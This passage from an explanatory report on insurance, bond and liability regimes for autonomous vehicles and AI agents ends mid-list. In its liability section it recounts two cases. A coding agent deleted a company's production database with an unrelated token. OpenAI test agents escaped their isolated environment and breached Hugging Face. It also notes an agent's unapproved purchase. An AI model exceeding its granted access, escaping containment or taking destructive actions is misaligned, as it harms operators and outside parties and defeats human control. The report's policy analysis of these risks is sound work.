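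By June the bill required $5 million for deployment too. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Bill Analysis* (2012) repeated the figure without explaining it. The deployment security was then meant to compensate people for losses "caused by a defect in the autonomous technology", words that the final act omits. The committee discussed privacy, independent testing and carmakers' fear of lawsuits over equipment that other companies had added to their cars, but not whether $5 million was enough. Google and an association of personal insurers supported the bill.

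The findings at the start of the act don't explain the amount either. Nothing in these documents indicates that anyone estimated the cost of a serious crash, the number of cars a company might run or the price of the coverage. The DMV's 2026 statement of reasons describes its revisions to the testing rules at length, but goes from the definitions to restrictions on heavy trucks without discussing the $5 million clause.

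Eleven other states now use $5 million somewhere in their testing requirements. They may have copied California or one another, since a figure already in use is easier to defend than a new one. Agreement among the states is therefore weak evidence that the amount is right.

Inflation has also reduced the value of the $5 million requirement. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 45% since 2012, so matching the original requirement would now take about $7.25 million. Section 38750 does not adjust the amount for inflation, and medical costs and jury awards can grow faster than consumer prices.

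### Comparing the amount with real losses

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Press reports in May 2024 put Cruise's settlement with her at $8 million to $12 million.

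That one injury cost at least $3 million more than California's required amount, and would have exceeded that amount even if it had been adjusted for inflation. Cruise, backed by General Motors, could pay. If a startup with a $5 million bond and no other money had caused the same injuries, the victim would have been left with $3 million to $7 million unpaid. She would also have needed a final court judgment before the surety owed her anything, because the bond does not cover a settlement that the manufacturer fails to honor.

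A much larger award came in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put their losses at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for a third of that, about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

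California's requirement would not have applied to that car even on a California road. Autopilot assists a driver who must keep watching the road, and section 38750 excludes systems that cannot drive without human control or monitoring. The car also belonged to a customer and was not a permitted test vehicle. The case still indicates what a jury may award when it blames a manufacturer for a death and a severe injury. Tesla's share of the compensation alone was more than eight times the $5 million California requires.

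Both cases are unusual. Most collisions damage only property or cause minor injuries, and $5 million would easily cover those losses. But companies can usually pay for small losses themselves, so a financial security requirement matters most after a rare, severe crash. In both of these cases, the loss was well above $5 million.

### Britain makes the insurer pay first

California's bond pays only after the victim has sued, won and failed to collect. By contrast, Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes a vehicle's insurer directly liable to people who suffer injury or damage in an accident the vehicle causes in Great Britain while driving itself. The Act applies only to vehicles that the government has recognized as able to drive themselves safely.

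Suppose a software fault makes a self-driving car in Leeds turn across a cycle lane and injure a cyclist, causing £200,000 in damages. The cyclist must show that the car caused the accident while driving itself, but need not prove that the software was defective or find out which company wrote it. The car's insurer pays the £200,000. If the manufacturer or a software supplier is legally responsible for the fault, the insurer can then claim the money from that company.

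The insurer may pay less if the cyclist was partly to blame. It can also refuse or limit a claim by its own policyholder if the accident resulted from software changes that the policy prohibited, or from the policyholder's failure to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still compensate other victims, though it may be able to recover the money from the policyholder.

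The Act relies on Britain's existing system of compulsory motor insurance, which requires unlimited cover for injuries and at least £1.2 million for property damage in one accident. A British court could award a severely injured person £10 million, and the insurer would have to pay all of it. Parliament therefore did not have to predict the cost of the worst injury, which a state must do when it chooses a fixed amount.

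An insurer is better able than an injured cyclist to pay for experts and wait years through a dispute with a software company. The manufacturer still has a reason to fix its software, because the insurer can try to recover the cost from it. That reason weakens if insurers find these claims too expensive to pursue or too difficult to prove. Insurers then bear the loss and pass it on to motorists through premiums.

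### Why vehicles suit a fixed amount

A fixed amount is easy to administer when the regulator can count the things that need coverage. Every self-driving car has an identification number, a license plate and a registered owner. Since 2026, California has also recorded which version of the driving software each test car uses. The DMV can compare its list of vehicles with its list of insurance policies and bonds.

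Crashes are also hard to miss. They injure someone or damage something, usually at a known time and place, and often with witnesses and a police report, so people seldom dispute that one happened. SB 1298 requires deployed vehicles to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and to preserve it for three years. Courts and insurers can use that data to establish whether the system or a person was driving, though they may still disagree about who was at fault.

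Insurers can also measure how much each fleet drives. For example, a hypothetical fleet drives 10 million miles a year and has one injury claim for every 5 million miles, at an average cost of $300,000. Its injury claims would be expected to cost $600,000 a year, or 6 cents a mile. If the fleet doubles its mileage on similar roads, the insurer can reasonably double the expected loss.

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, now has a long enough record for such calculations. In its own published comparisons, covering more than 100 million driverless miles, the company found far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. These comparisons measure how often people are hurt and are less useful for estimating how much the worst crash might cost, which determines whether $5 million is enough.

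The damage from a single crash is also limited, because a car can hit only the people and property in its path. A software fault could affect a whole fleet, but the crashes would happen one at a time, and the company could take its cars off the road after the first few. An AI purchasing agent has no license plate or odometer, and it could send thousands of mistaken orders before anyone noticed the first, so a legislature would have much less basis for setting an amount.

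## Who has proposed such requirements for AI agents, and what would they demand?

In 2020, before today's agents existed, the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for AI, with specific amounts. Most later proposals give no amount, and they differ on whether the developer, the deployer or the agent itself should carry the insurance. The main bills in Congress rely on registration or audits rather than insurance.

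### The European Parliament's plan

In October 2020 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a regulation on liability for AI, and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for the harm those systems caused. It defined high risk as a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause random harm beyond what people could reasonably expect, and an annex was to list the systems that qualified.

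Two kinds of operator would have needed liability insurance. The "frontend operator" controls the risk of running the system and benefits from its use, which usually means a deployer such as the furniture maker. The "backend operator" continuously shapes the technology and supplies data or support, as many agent developers and model providers do.

The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury, and at €1 million for property damage or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. The required insurance had to cover these amounts. If one operation of a system harmed several people and their claims exceeded the cap, each would receive proportionally less. For example, if a faulty update canceled 500 suppliers' contracts and each supplier lost €60,000, they would share €1 million, or €2,000 each, provided a court treated the cancellations as one operation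 and accepted that the losses qualified. The suppliers could still bring separate claims under contract or product liability law.

Because of the caps, insurers would have known the most they could owe under these rules. California's $5 million is not a cap on liability, since victims can claim more from the manufacturer. The European draft also had no equivalent of the California DMV's system for filing proof of cover.

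The resolution did not bind the Commission, and European insurers opposed mandatory insurance. In September 2022 the Commission proposed a weaker AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove causation but required no insurance. The Commission committed only to review later whether strict liability and insurance were necessary. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires insurance for the outside bodies that assess certain high-risk systems, but not for the companies that build or use those systems.

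### Mandates for developers and deployers

In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) argued for insurance requirements for AI agents specifically. The researchers were from the Institute for Law & AI, Oxford and the Japanese insurance group Aioi Nissay Dowa, whose research arm paid for the report. The group already sells cover for AI agents and would benefit from a mandate.

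Weil and colleagues contrast agents with self-driving cars. As cars drive themselves, liability moves from drivers to manufacturers, which can usually pay, and crashes should become rarer as the technology improves. Agents may become more dangerous as they improve, because a more capable agent can do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal or follows a criminal's instructions. Many of the companies building agents are startups that could not pay a large damages award. Weil and colleagues therefore see a stronger case for requiring cover for agents than for self-driving cars, although US states have so far required it only for the cars.

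They would apply the insurance duty to AI agents and AI-related cyber risks, and mention developers, providers and users as possible policyholders. They see practical limits to insuring users, especially those who run models that anyone can download. They mainly propose liability insurance, but also consider letting companies prove in other ways that they can pay. They want cover to be proportionate to the potential harm, but give no figure and do not name a supervisor. They pair the insurance duty with strict liability, which courts could adopt on their own, whereas the insurance duty would need new legislation.

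Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that insurers price policies based on a measurement of the agent's "agency". They divide agency into how rigidly a system keeps its preferences, how far it acts without supervision and how persistently it pursues a goal. They would measure these traits with linear probes, simple statistical models trained to detect them in an AI model's internal activity. A developer could also use the probes to strengthen or weaken each trait.

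Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators require a minimum level of insurance, and that insurers charge more for systems with high measured agency in sensitive fields unless these have extra safeguards. They do not say how large the minimum should be or propose that it rise with agency.

They acknowledge that their approach still needs testing. It also requires access to a model's internal activity, which an agent developer renting a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic would not normally have. Measured agency may also be a poor guide to possible losses, since a persistent agent with a $500 spending limit can waste less money than a hesitant one with access to the company's main bank account.

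### Agents that hold cover or post collateral

Some researchers would have the agent itself provide the financial security. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, imagines agents that own digital wallets and trade over blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. At first, each agent's creator or operator would be fully liable for it. Later, agents would carry liability insurance or lock up cryptocurrency as a stake that could compensate victims. Insurers would set premiums using the agent's reputation, safety certificates and past performance, and a poor record would increase the required stake.

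Since no jurisdiction treats an agent as a legal person, a stake is in practice a deposit from whoever funded the wallet. If the furniture maker's agent had a $20,000 stake, the hinge supplier would still be $40,000 short unless it could recover the rest from a company. Xu does not specify an amount or who would set it.

A developer could also escape a bad reputation by retiring the agent and launching a copy under a new name, because in this design an agent can create its own identity as soon as it starts running. To prevent this, regulators would have to trace each identity to a responsible company, which would bring back much of the human supervision that the design is meant to remove. Automatic payment from a stake also requires someone to decide whether the agent caused the loss.

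Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents*, consider giving highly autonomous agents a limited legal status similar to a company's. They present this as an idea for discussion rather than a plan for immediate adoption. The cover an agent needs would depend on its risk category:

| Risk category | Examples | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Warfare agents, mass surveillance | None, because the agent is banned |
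| High | Medical diagnosis, financial management | Compulsory, with registration as a legal entity and frequent audits |
| Moderate | Customer service, workplace tools | Compulsory, with periodic audits |
| Minimal | Personal assistants, smart devices | Optional |

Developers, regulators, auditors and others would govern the new legal entities by voting in a decentralized body. Chaffer and colleagues give no amounts. They illustrate the need for consumer insurance with a personal assistant that makes a large payment outside its user's limits, yet their proposal makes insurance optional for personal assistants. Whether an agent is allowed to spend money would be a better test of whether it needs insurance than whether it is labelled an "assistant".

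Separate legal status could also leave victims unpaid, as a subsidiary with few assets can, unless the developer remained liable too. Chaffer and colleagues do say developers and operators should remain accountable.

### A compensation fund instead of individual cover

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, compares lawsuits, legal protection for developers that accept audits or disclose more, and no-fault compensation. It does not propose an insurance mandate.

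One of its examples is Operator, an experimental OpenAI agent that spent $31.43 of a Washington Post reporter's money on eggs without his approval. OpenAI's safeguard against such purchases failed. Under a no-fault scheme, the reporter would need to show only that the loss happened and belonged to a covered category. Haykel suggests starting with a pilot for financial agents that covers unauthorized transactions above a minimum size.

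Such a fund could pay even if the developer went bankrupt. The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, one of Haykel's models, pays when the responsible company cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money from that company. A similar fund for agents would spread unpaid losses across the industry without requiring each developer to find its own insurer.

The fund's weakness is that equal contributions would give developers no financial reason to add safeguards. Haykel also warns of adverse selection if membership is voluntary, and of too little data to set contributions. Recovering money from the responsible company would restore some deterrence, but only if that company had assets. The report doesn't specify the fund's size or who would administer it.

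### Should insurers or paid auditors check AI developers?

Weil's July 2026 proposal responds to a different plan for private oversight of frontier AI (the most capable models). Under that plan, the state chooses the safety outcomes it wants and licenses independent verification organizations (IVOs), which compete to certify developers. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets". The policy writer Dean Ball supports a version that he compares to bank supervision, and the nonprofit Fathom has turned it into model legislation.

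Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers, they say, could hire specialists and revise their tests as models change. Competition among verifiers would reward better methods, and the state could revoke the license of one that was too lenient.

Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling securities could shop among credit-rating agencies for a favorable rating, and Weil expects AI developers to do the same. A regulator could police the verifiers only if it had the technical expertise that the plan assumes it lacks. A bill that offered legal protection in return for certification would make this worse, because developers would aim to earn the certificate instead of looking for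 every worthwhile precaution.

Under California's failed bill SB 813, the state attorney general would have authorized private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits. Haykel had already warned that these bodies might compete by being lenient, and that an audit could become outdated within weeks. Among other changes, Haykel suggested protecting developers only from claims by their own customers, so that outsiders could still sue.

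Weil would give the verifier's job to insurers:

- Frontier developers would have to carry liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances, license the insurers, and check their solvency and conduct.
- Each insurer would assess the developer with its own specialists or hire an outside firm. It could set safety conditions and demand fixes during the policy.
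- Policies would last a year and cover the developer's operations as a whole. A major training run, a public release of a model's weights or unexpected new capabilities would trigger a fresh assessment, while ordinary updates would not.
- Premiums would depend on the computing power used in training, safety test results and how widely the developer deploys its models. Developers whose systems were hard to evaluate would pay more.
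- Developers would bear part of each loss and receive no legal immunity. Insurers would have to disclose their risk assessments and would be liable for false ones.

A developer could still shop around for a lenient insurer, but an insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the claims, while an auditor that does so may lose only its reputation or license. Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who needed reliable tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that this works because the products' buyers are usually the people at risk, which is often untrue of frontier AI.

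An insurer has no financial incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit. Suppose a developer has $1 billion of cover. Each year, its model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage in a cyberattack and a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $10 million a year, twice the $5 million from the cyberattack. But the insurer would pay at most $1 billion toward the catastrophe, so that risk adds only $10,000 a year to its expected claims.

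Weil accepts this limit and would keep public oversight for risks that premiums do not reflect, along with separate liability tools for catastrophes. Weil also argues that precautions such as containing models during tests and monitoring agents reduce both ordinary and extreme risks. That is plausible for containment but less convincing for a precaution that matters only in a catastrophe, since the insurer would have almost no financial reason to require it.

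Insurers may also protect themselves by narrowing the policy instead of making the developer safer. If the policy excluded cyberattacks, the insurer in the example would have no reason to examine that risk. To prevent this, the law would have to specify which losses a policy must cover, as the prescribed amendment for US trucking policies does. Weil does not set out such terms. Harms for which no court would hold the developer liable would also not affect the premium, but a verifier could still refuse to certify a model because of them.

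Insurers have better incentives than independent verifiers for losses that courts will make developers pay and that fit within the policy limit. For other losses, the case for independent verifiers is stronger, provided someone other than the developer chooses them. The two can also work together under Weil's proposal, which would let an insurer hire an outside firm to do the assessment. The firm would then answer to a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong.

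### Would Weil's proposal work for agent developers and deployers?

Weil's case for insuring frontier developers relies partly on their wealth, because companies that raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums that match their risks. A small agent developer may be unable to afford such premiums, although the case for requiring it to have insurance is stronger because of the judgment-proof problem. Most of its possible losses are also small enough to insure, apart from accumulation risk.

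Individual inspection is harder to justify at this scale. If a thorough assessment of an agent cost $150,000, a frontier developer could easily afford it, but the $1 million agent developer in the earlier example would pay more for the assessment than for its $100,000 premium. Its insurer would probably rely on a questionnaire or a standard certificate instead. If the developer paid for the certificate, some of the conflict of interest would return, though insurers could refuse certificates from bodies whose customers kept causing claims.

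An agent developer also depends on a model it doesn't control. If the provider updates the model, thousands of agents could behave differently, so an insurer would need to know when a model had changed and which policyholders used it. Weil's triggers for a new assessment would work best if model providers had to report these changes to insurers.

For deployers, the amount of computing power used in training is little guide to the risk. The furniture maker's insurer would want to know how much the agent can spend, which contracts it can cancel and who reviews its decisions. An annual policy covering all of a company's operations resembles ordinary business insurance, so this part of the proposal would be easy to apply to deployers. But a universal mandate would also apply to families whose agents book holidays, and Weil sets no size or spending threshold because the proposal does not cover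 them.

### What the bills would require

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released a discussion draft of a bill on AI agents on June 29, 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026). He introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, and the Congressional Record (2026) lists him as the only sponsor. The June draft, published by his office as *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would not require anyone to hold insurance, a bond or reserves. The introduced bill builds on that draft but may be worded differently.

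The draft would give people the right to use an agent on any online platform with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Anyone who offers or runs the agent, including people who run one only for themselves, would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC could let applicants register by vouching for their own compliance, but it or a recognized certification body would have to evaluate the registration within 180 days.

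An agent would have to follow its user's directions, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with reasonable care and keep records of its actions. The FTC could remove a provider from the register or fine it, counting each affected user as a separate violation. But neither power ensures that a provider can compensate victims, and the draft does not expressly let users sue for breaches of these duties.

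Certification would create a presumption that a provider had complied. No certification body could earn most of its revenue from a single agent provider or platform. But a body could still earn all its revenue from the companies it certifies, so Weil's objection to paid auditors would apply here too.

If the furniture maker's agent had bought the walnut veneer on a platform covered by the bill, the agent would have broken its duty to follow directions, and the furniture maker could complain to the FTC. The hinge supplier would have no comparable protection, because the duties are owed to the user. However, the draft tells federal agencies to form a working group on harms that agents cause to businesses and the government through fraud, misuse or honest mistakes. The group would propose ways to prevent those harms, and its proposals might eventually include insurance.

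The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner cited an attack on the AI company Hugging Face when he introduced the bill. OpenAI had disclosed that day that agents it was testing had escaped a supposedly isolated environment and carried out the attack. The June draft would not have applied to those agents, because it is limited to agents that a user has authorized to deal with a large platform. The policy Weil proposes would cover all of a developer's operations, so it could cover liability for a failed test.

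The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, takes the IVO approach. According to Weil, it would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Weil says that linking this system to insurance would take an amendment, which indicates that the bill does not already require coverage.

New York's A3356 would instead require a state license for high-risk advanced AI systems. A license alone does not show that a company can pay, but a regulator could also ask for an insurance certificate or a bond when issuing one, as the California DMV does with testing permits.

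As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have enacted a financial security requirement specifically for software agents. Connecticut has come closer to the IVO model with a 2026 AI law that creates a pilot with up to five verifiers. Their certificates can help a company in court but don't fully protect it from liability.

An older rule may still apply to an agent because of what it does. EU payment law, for example, requires companies that initiate payments from customers' bank accounts to hold professional indemnity insurance or a comparable guarantee. A shopping service whose agent made such payments could need this cover, while a service whose agent only canceled contracts or deleted records would not.

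In the table below, "not stated" marks a decision that a proposal leaves to legislators or regulators.

| Proposal | Who must have cover | For what harm | Instrument | Amount | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament, 2020 | Frontend and backend operators of high-risk AI | Injury, property damage and some economic loss | Liability insurance | Enough for caps of €2 million and €1 million | Not stated |
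| Weil and colleagues | Developers, providers or users; choice left open | Harm from agents and AI-related cyber risks | Liability insurance, possibly other proof | Not stated | Not stated |
| Chaffer and colleagues | High- and moderate-risk agents or their operators | Damage that agents cause | Insurance | Not stated | Decentralized governance body |
| Haykel | Nobody individually | Categories chosen for a no-fault fund | Industry-financed fund, as an option | Not stated | Not stated |
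| Boddy and Joseph | Not stated | Harm from agents; categories not stated | Insurance | Minimum not stated | Regulators, not named |
| Xu | Agents, after an initial period of sponsor liability | Damage that agents cause | Insurance or staked cryptocurrency | Not stated | Not stated |
| Weil | Frontier developers | Insurable harm for which they are liable | Liability insurance | Government sets it; no figure | Government for solvency; insurers for safety |
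| AI AGENT Act, June 2026 draft | Nobody | No cover required; duties protect users | None; registration, certification and fines | None | FTC |
| FRONTIER Act, as Weil describes it | Nobody | No cover required; audits examine risk management | None; licensed verifiers | None | Federal overseers |

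## Who is liable when an AI agent causes a loss?

Liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes, so requiring it protects victims only if someone owes them compensation. We have so far assumed that the furniture maker owes compensation to its hinge supplier. Two incidents in 2026 show how hard it can be to establish whether anyone owes compensation and, if so, which company.

### The PocketOS deletion

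PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was doing a routine task for the company in a staging environment, where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

PocketOS's founder, Crane, described the incident in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an access token from an unrelated file. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and its backups, which were both on that volume.

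On Saturday morning, rental companies had customers at their counters and no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway then recovered the missing data from its own disaster backups, about 30 minutes after its chief executive contacted Crane, according to Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. The lasting losses were therefore staff time, disrupted business and perhaps some lost customers.

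### Four legal routes

A contract claim requires a promise and a breach of it. The rental companies have contracts with PocketOS, and PocketOS has contracts with Anysphere and Railway. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so it may have had no contract with Anthropic.

A claimant can sue for negligence without having a contract with the defendant, but must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused a foreseeable loss. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI companies strictly liable, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Most claimants would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its AI, and there are few standards for doing these things.

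Foreseeability is another obstacle. Yao (2026) points out in *Acting with AI* that neither the developer nor the user can predict the exact steps an agent will take. The legal scholar Anat Lior replied that courts could ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable. Crane's post lists earlier cases in which Cursor users reported destructive actions. That history would help PocketOS show that Anysphere could have foreseen the deletion, but Anysphere could answer that PocketOS should have foreseen it too.

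Product liability requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. The American Law Institute's summary of US law, cited in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), defines a product mainly as tangible property distributed commercially. Software fits that definition poorly, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI proceed, so it is still unsettled whether software counts as a product.

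Under agency law, a principal is liable for what its agent does within the authority the principal has given it. An agent in this legal sense is a person or a company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Li discusses, a California federal court in 2024 let a discrimination suit over AI screening of job applicants proceed. The court accepted that Workday, which supplied the software, could be liable as an agent of the employers who used it. This was an early ruling on employment law, and it did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

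### Purely financial losses

US courts generally do not let people sue in negligence for a purely financial loss, meaning one that does not result from an injury to them or damage to their property. In October 2015 a gas storage field near Los Angeles started leaking. The leak lasted months, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses lost customers but suffered no injury or property damage, and the Supreme Court of California held in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that they could not recover their lost income from the gas company. Without such a rule, one careless act could lead to claims from the shops, the shops' suppliers, and the suppliers' employees.

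The same court made an exception in *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), allowing a restaurant to sue a contractor for business it lost when renovation work ran late, although the contractor's agreement was with the restaurant's landlord. The work was meant to affect that particular restaurant, and the restaurant's loss was easy to foresee. A rental company would have difficulty making the same argument against Anysphere, which sells a general programming tool and probably did not know the rental company existed.

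The rule matters a great deal for AI agents because many of their likely mistakes involve orders, payments and contracts. The hinge supplier can sue the furniture maker for breach of contract, since the rule does not apply to contract claims. But a negligence claim against the developer of the purchasing agent will probably fail because the supplier's $60,000 loss is purely financial.

Deleted data is a harder case because US courts have not agreed on whether data counts as property for the purposes of the rule. If a court regards PocketOS's database as property, the deletion is property damage and PocketOS can avoid the rule.

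### Liability caps in software contracts

A customer with a contract can claim for financial losses, but software companies usually limit what they will pay. The limits described here come from published terms, some dated after the incident, and PocketOS may have agreed to different terms.

Under Anysphere's *Terms of Service*, as of September 2026, a customer who lets Cursor run code without review assumes all the risks, expressly including data loss. Anysphere also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits and caps its total liability at the greater of six months' fees or $100. If a company has signed a separate master agreement, that agreement applies instead. Schneider (2025), in *Cursor details AI limitations and forbids some prompts*, recorded that a June 2025 update, made before the PocketOS incident, already put the risk of relying on Cursor's suggestions on users.

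Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* exclude liability for lost data, profits and contracts, and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap also applies to claims for negligence and strict product liability. Anthropic promises to defend customers against third-party claims that its service infringed intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgments, but it makes no such promise for other claims. If Anysphere compensated PocketOS and then tried to recover the money from Anthropic under these terms, the cap might be high, because a large agent developer buys a lot of computing from its model provider. The exclusion of lost data and profits would still defeat most of the claim.

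Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* excludes liability for lost data, caps other damages at 12 months' payments and makes customers responsible for their own backups. The liability limits do not apply to fraud, willful misconduct or gross negligence (roughly, an extreme lack of care). PocketOS could argue that Railway was grossly negligent because its website gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, while its programming interface deleted the same data at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface, but US courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier negligence.

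The same agreement could even require PocketOS to pay Railway, because a customer must cover Railway's losses from outsiders' claims that result from the customer's negligence. If a rental company sued Railway, and a court found that PocketOS had carelessly left a powerful token where an agent could find it, Railway could recover its losses from PocketOS.

The law restricts how far companies can limit their liability by contract. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code, for example, voids contract terms that would excuse a company from liability for its own fraud or willful injury. An ordinary software mistake is neither of these, and courts usually enforce liability caps in contracts between businesses.

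Liability caps can limit what a developer owes to a small fraction of the loss. Suppose again that a faulty update leads a purchasing agent to cancel a $60,000 contract at each of 500 furniture makers, each of which pays $200 a month for the agent. The suppliers lose $30 million and recover it from the furniture makers. With a cap of six months' fees, each furniture maker can recover at most $1,200 from the developer, or $600,000 for all 500, which is 2% of the loss. The developer with $1 million in assets can pay that without insurance, so a compulsory $10 million policy would not increase what the furniture makers recover.

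The suppliers never accepted the liability cap, so it does not bind them. But without a contract they must sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence and product liability, where the rule on purely financial losses makes it hard to recover them. A financial security requirement for agent developers would therefore do little to compensate such losses unless the same law also made developers liable for them and barred developers from excluding or limiting that liability by contract.

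### Who could claim after the PocketOS deletion?

The rental companies' best claim is against PocketOS, which had promised them a working service. PocketOS cannot avoid liability by arguing that the agent acted on its own. AI systems are not legal persons, and in California AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using its autonomy as a defense. Defendants can still argue that they took reasonable care or that someone else shares the blame. How much PocketOS owes depends on its own customer terms, which may also cap its liability.

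| Claim | Best route | What is settled | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS against Anysphere | Contract | The cap is low if the standard terms apply | Whether PocketOS signed a separate agreement or let Cursor run code without review |
| PocketOS against Anthropic | Negligence or product liability | The agent's autonomy is no defense in California | Whether a model provider owes a duty here, and whether a model is a product |
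| PocketOS against Railway | Contract | Ordinary carelessness falls under the cap on enterprise terms | Which terms applied, and whether Railway was grossly negligent |
| Rental companies against PocketOS | Contract | PocketOS cannot blame the agent | The amount, which depends on PocketOS's terms |
| Rental companies against the other three | Negligence | Courts usually reject claims for purely financial loss | Whether an exception applies |

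Of the four companies, PocketOS is thus the most likely to owe money to others and the least able to pass the cost on. It is also probably the smallest.

### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and accessed some internal datasets and credentials (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company hired outside forensic specialists, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At the time of the disclosure, it did not yet know who was responsible.

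Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. The models broke out of an isolated environment to get the test's solutions. OpenAI later said that the models had also used four accounts on four other services.

Fewer companies could be liable here than in the PocketOS case. OpenAI trained the models, built the test and ran the agents, so it was the model provider, agent developer and deployer. Hugging Face had no part in the test and had not agreed to any cap on losses from it. A product liability claim would be difficult, because OpenAI was testing the agents rather than selling them, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

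A negligence claim looks stronger. OpenAI disclosed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The staff who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious this was. A claimant would argue that the company had seen the warning signs and restarted the tests anyway. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the known weaknesses first, and that nobody had seen agents do anything like this before.

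Laws against hacking may be hard to apply to an AI agent's intrusion. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some victims recover the cost of investigating an intrusion and restoring their systems. But it applies to people who knowingly or intentionally break in, and OpenAI describes the agents' conduct as actions "that no human directed". Hugging Face would have to persuade a court to treat the intrusion as a deliberate act by OpenAI. In a negligence claim, it would not need to prove intent, but it might have to show that the breach damaged its property and did not just cost it money.

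A court may never decide these points for Hugging Face. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". Instead of suing, he wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). A gift of computing power might repair the relationship, but liability policies typically do not cover a policyholder's voluntary payments.

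A public interest law group did sue OpenAI, though it was not the victim. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that the group filed in California state court on September 29 and accused OpenAI of failing to rein in hundreds of agents that it knew were out of control. The group argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants a court order against further hacking, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Such an order could make testing safer, but it would not compensate Hugging Face.

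### Three ways to assign blame

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI agents have no intentions, so the law should attribute their acts to the people or companies that act as their principals. Li treats this as a principle few lawyers dispute. This principle is easy to apply in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI is the only candidate for principal. In the PocketOS case, the natural principal is PocketOS, which put the agent to work. But Anysphere also had control over the agent through its design and standing instructions, so the principle alone does not settle how the two companies should share the loss.

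Yao proposes an interaction-based framework, in which the relationship between the person and the AI system at the moment of harm determines who pays:

- If the person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool, ordinary product liability law applies.
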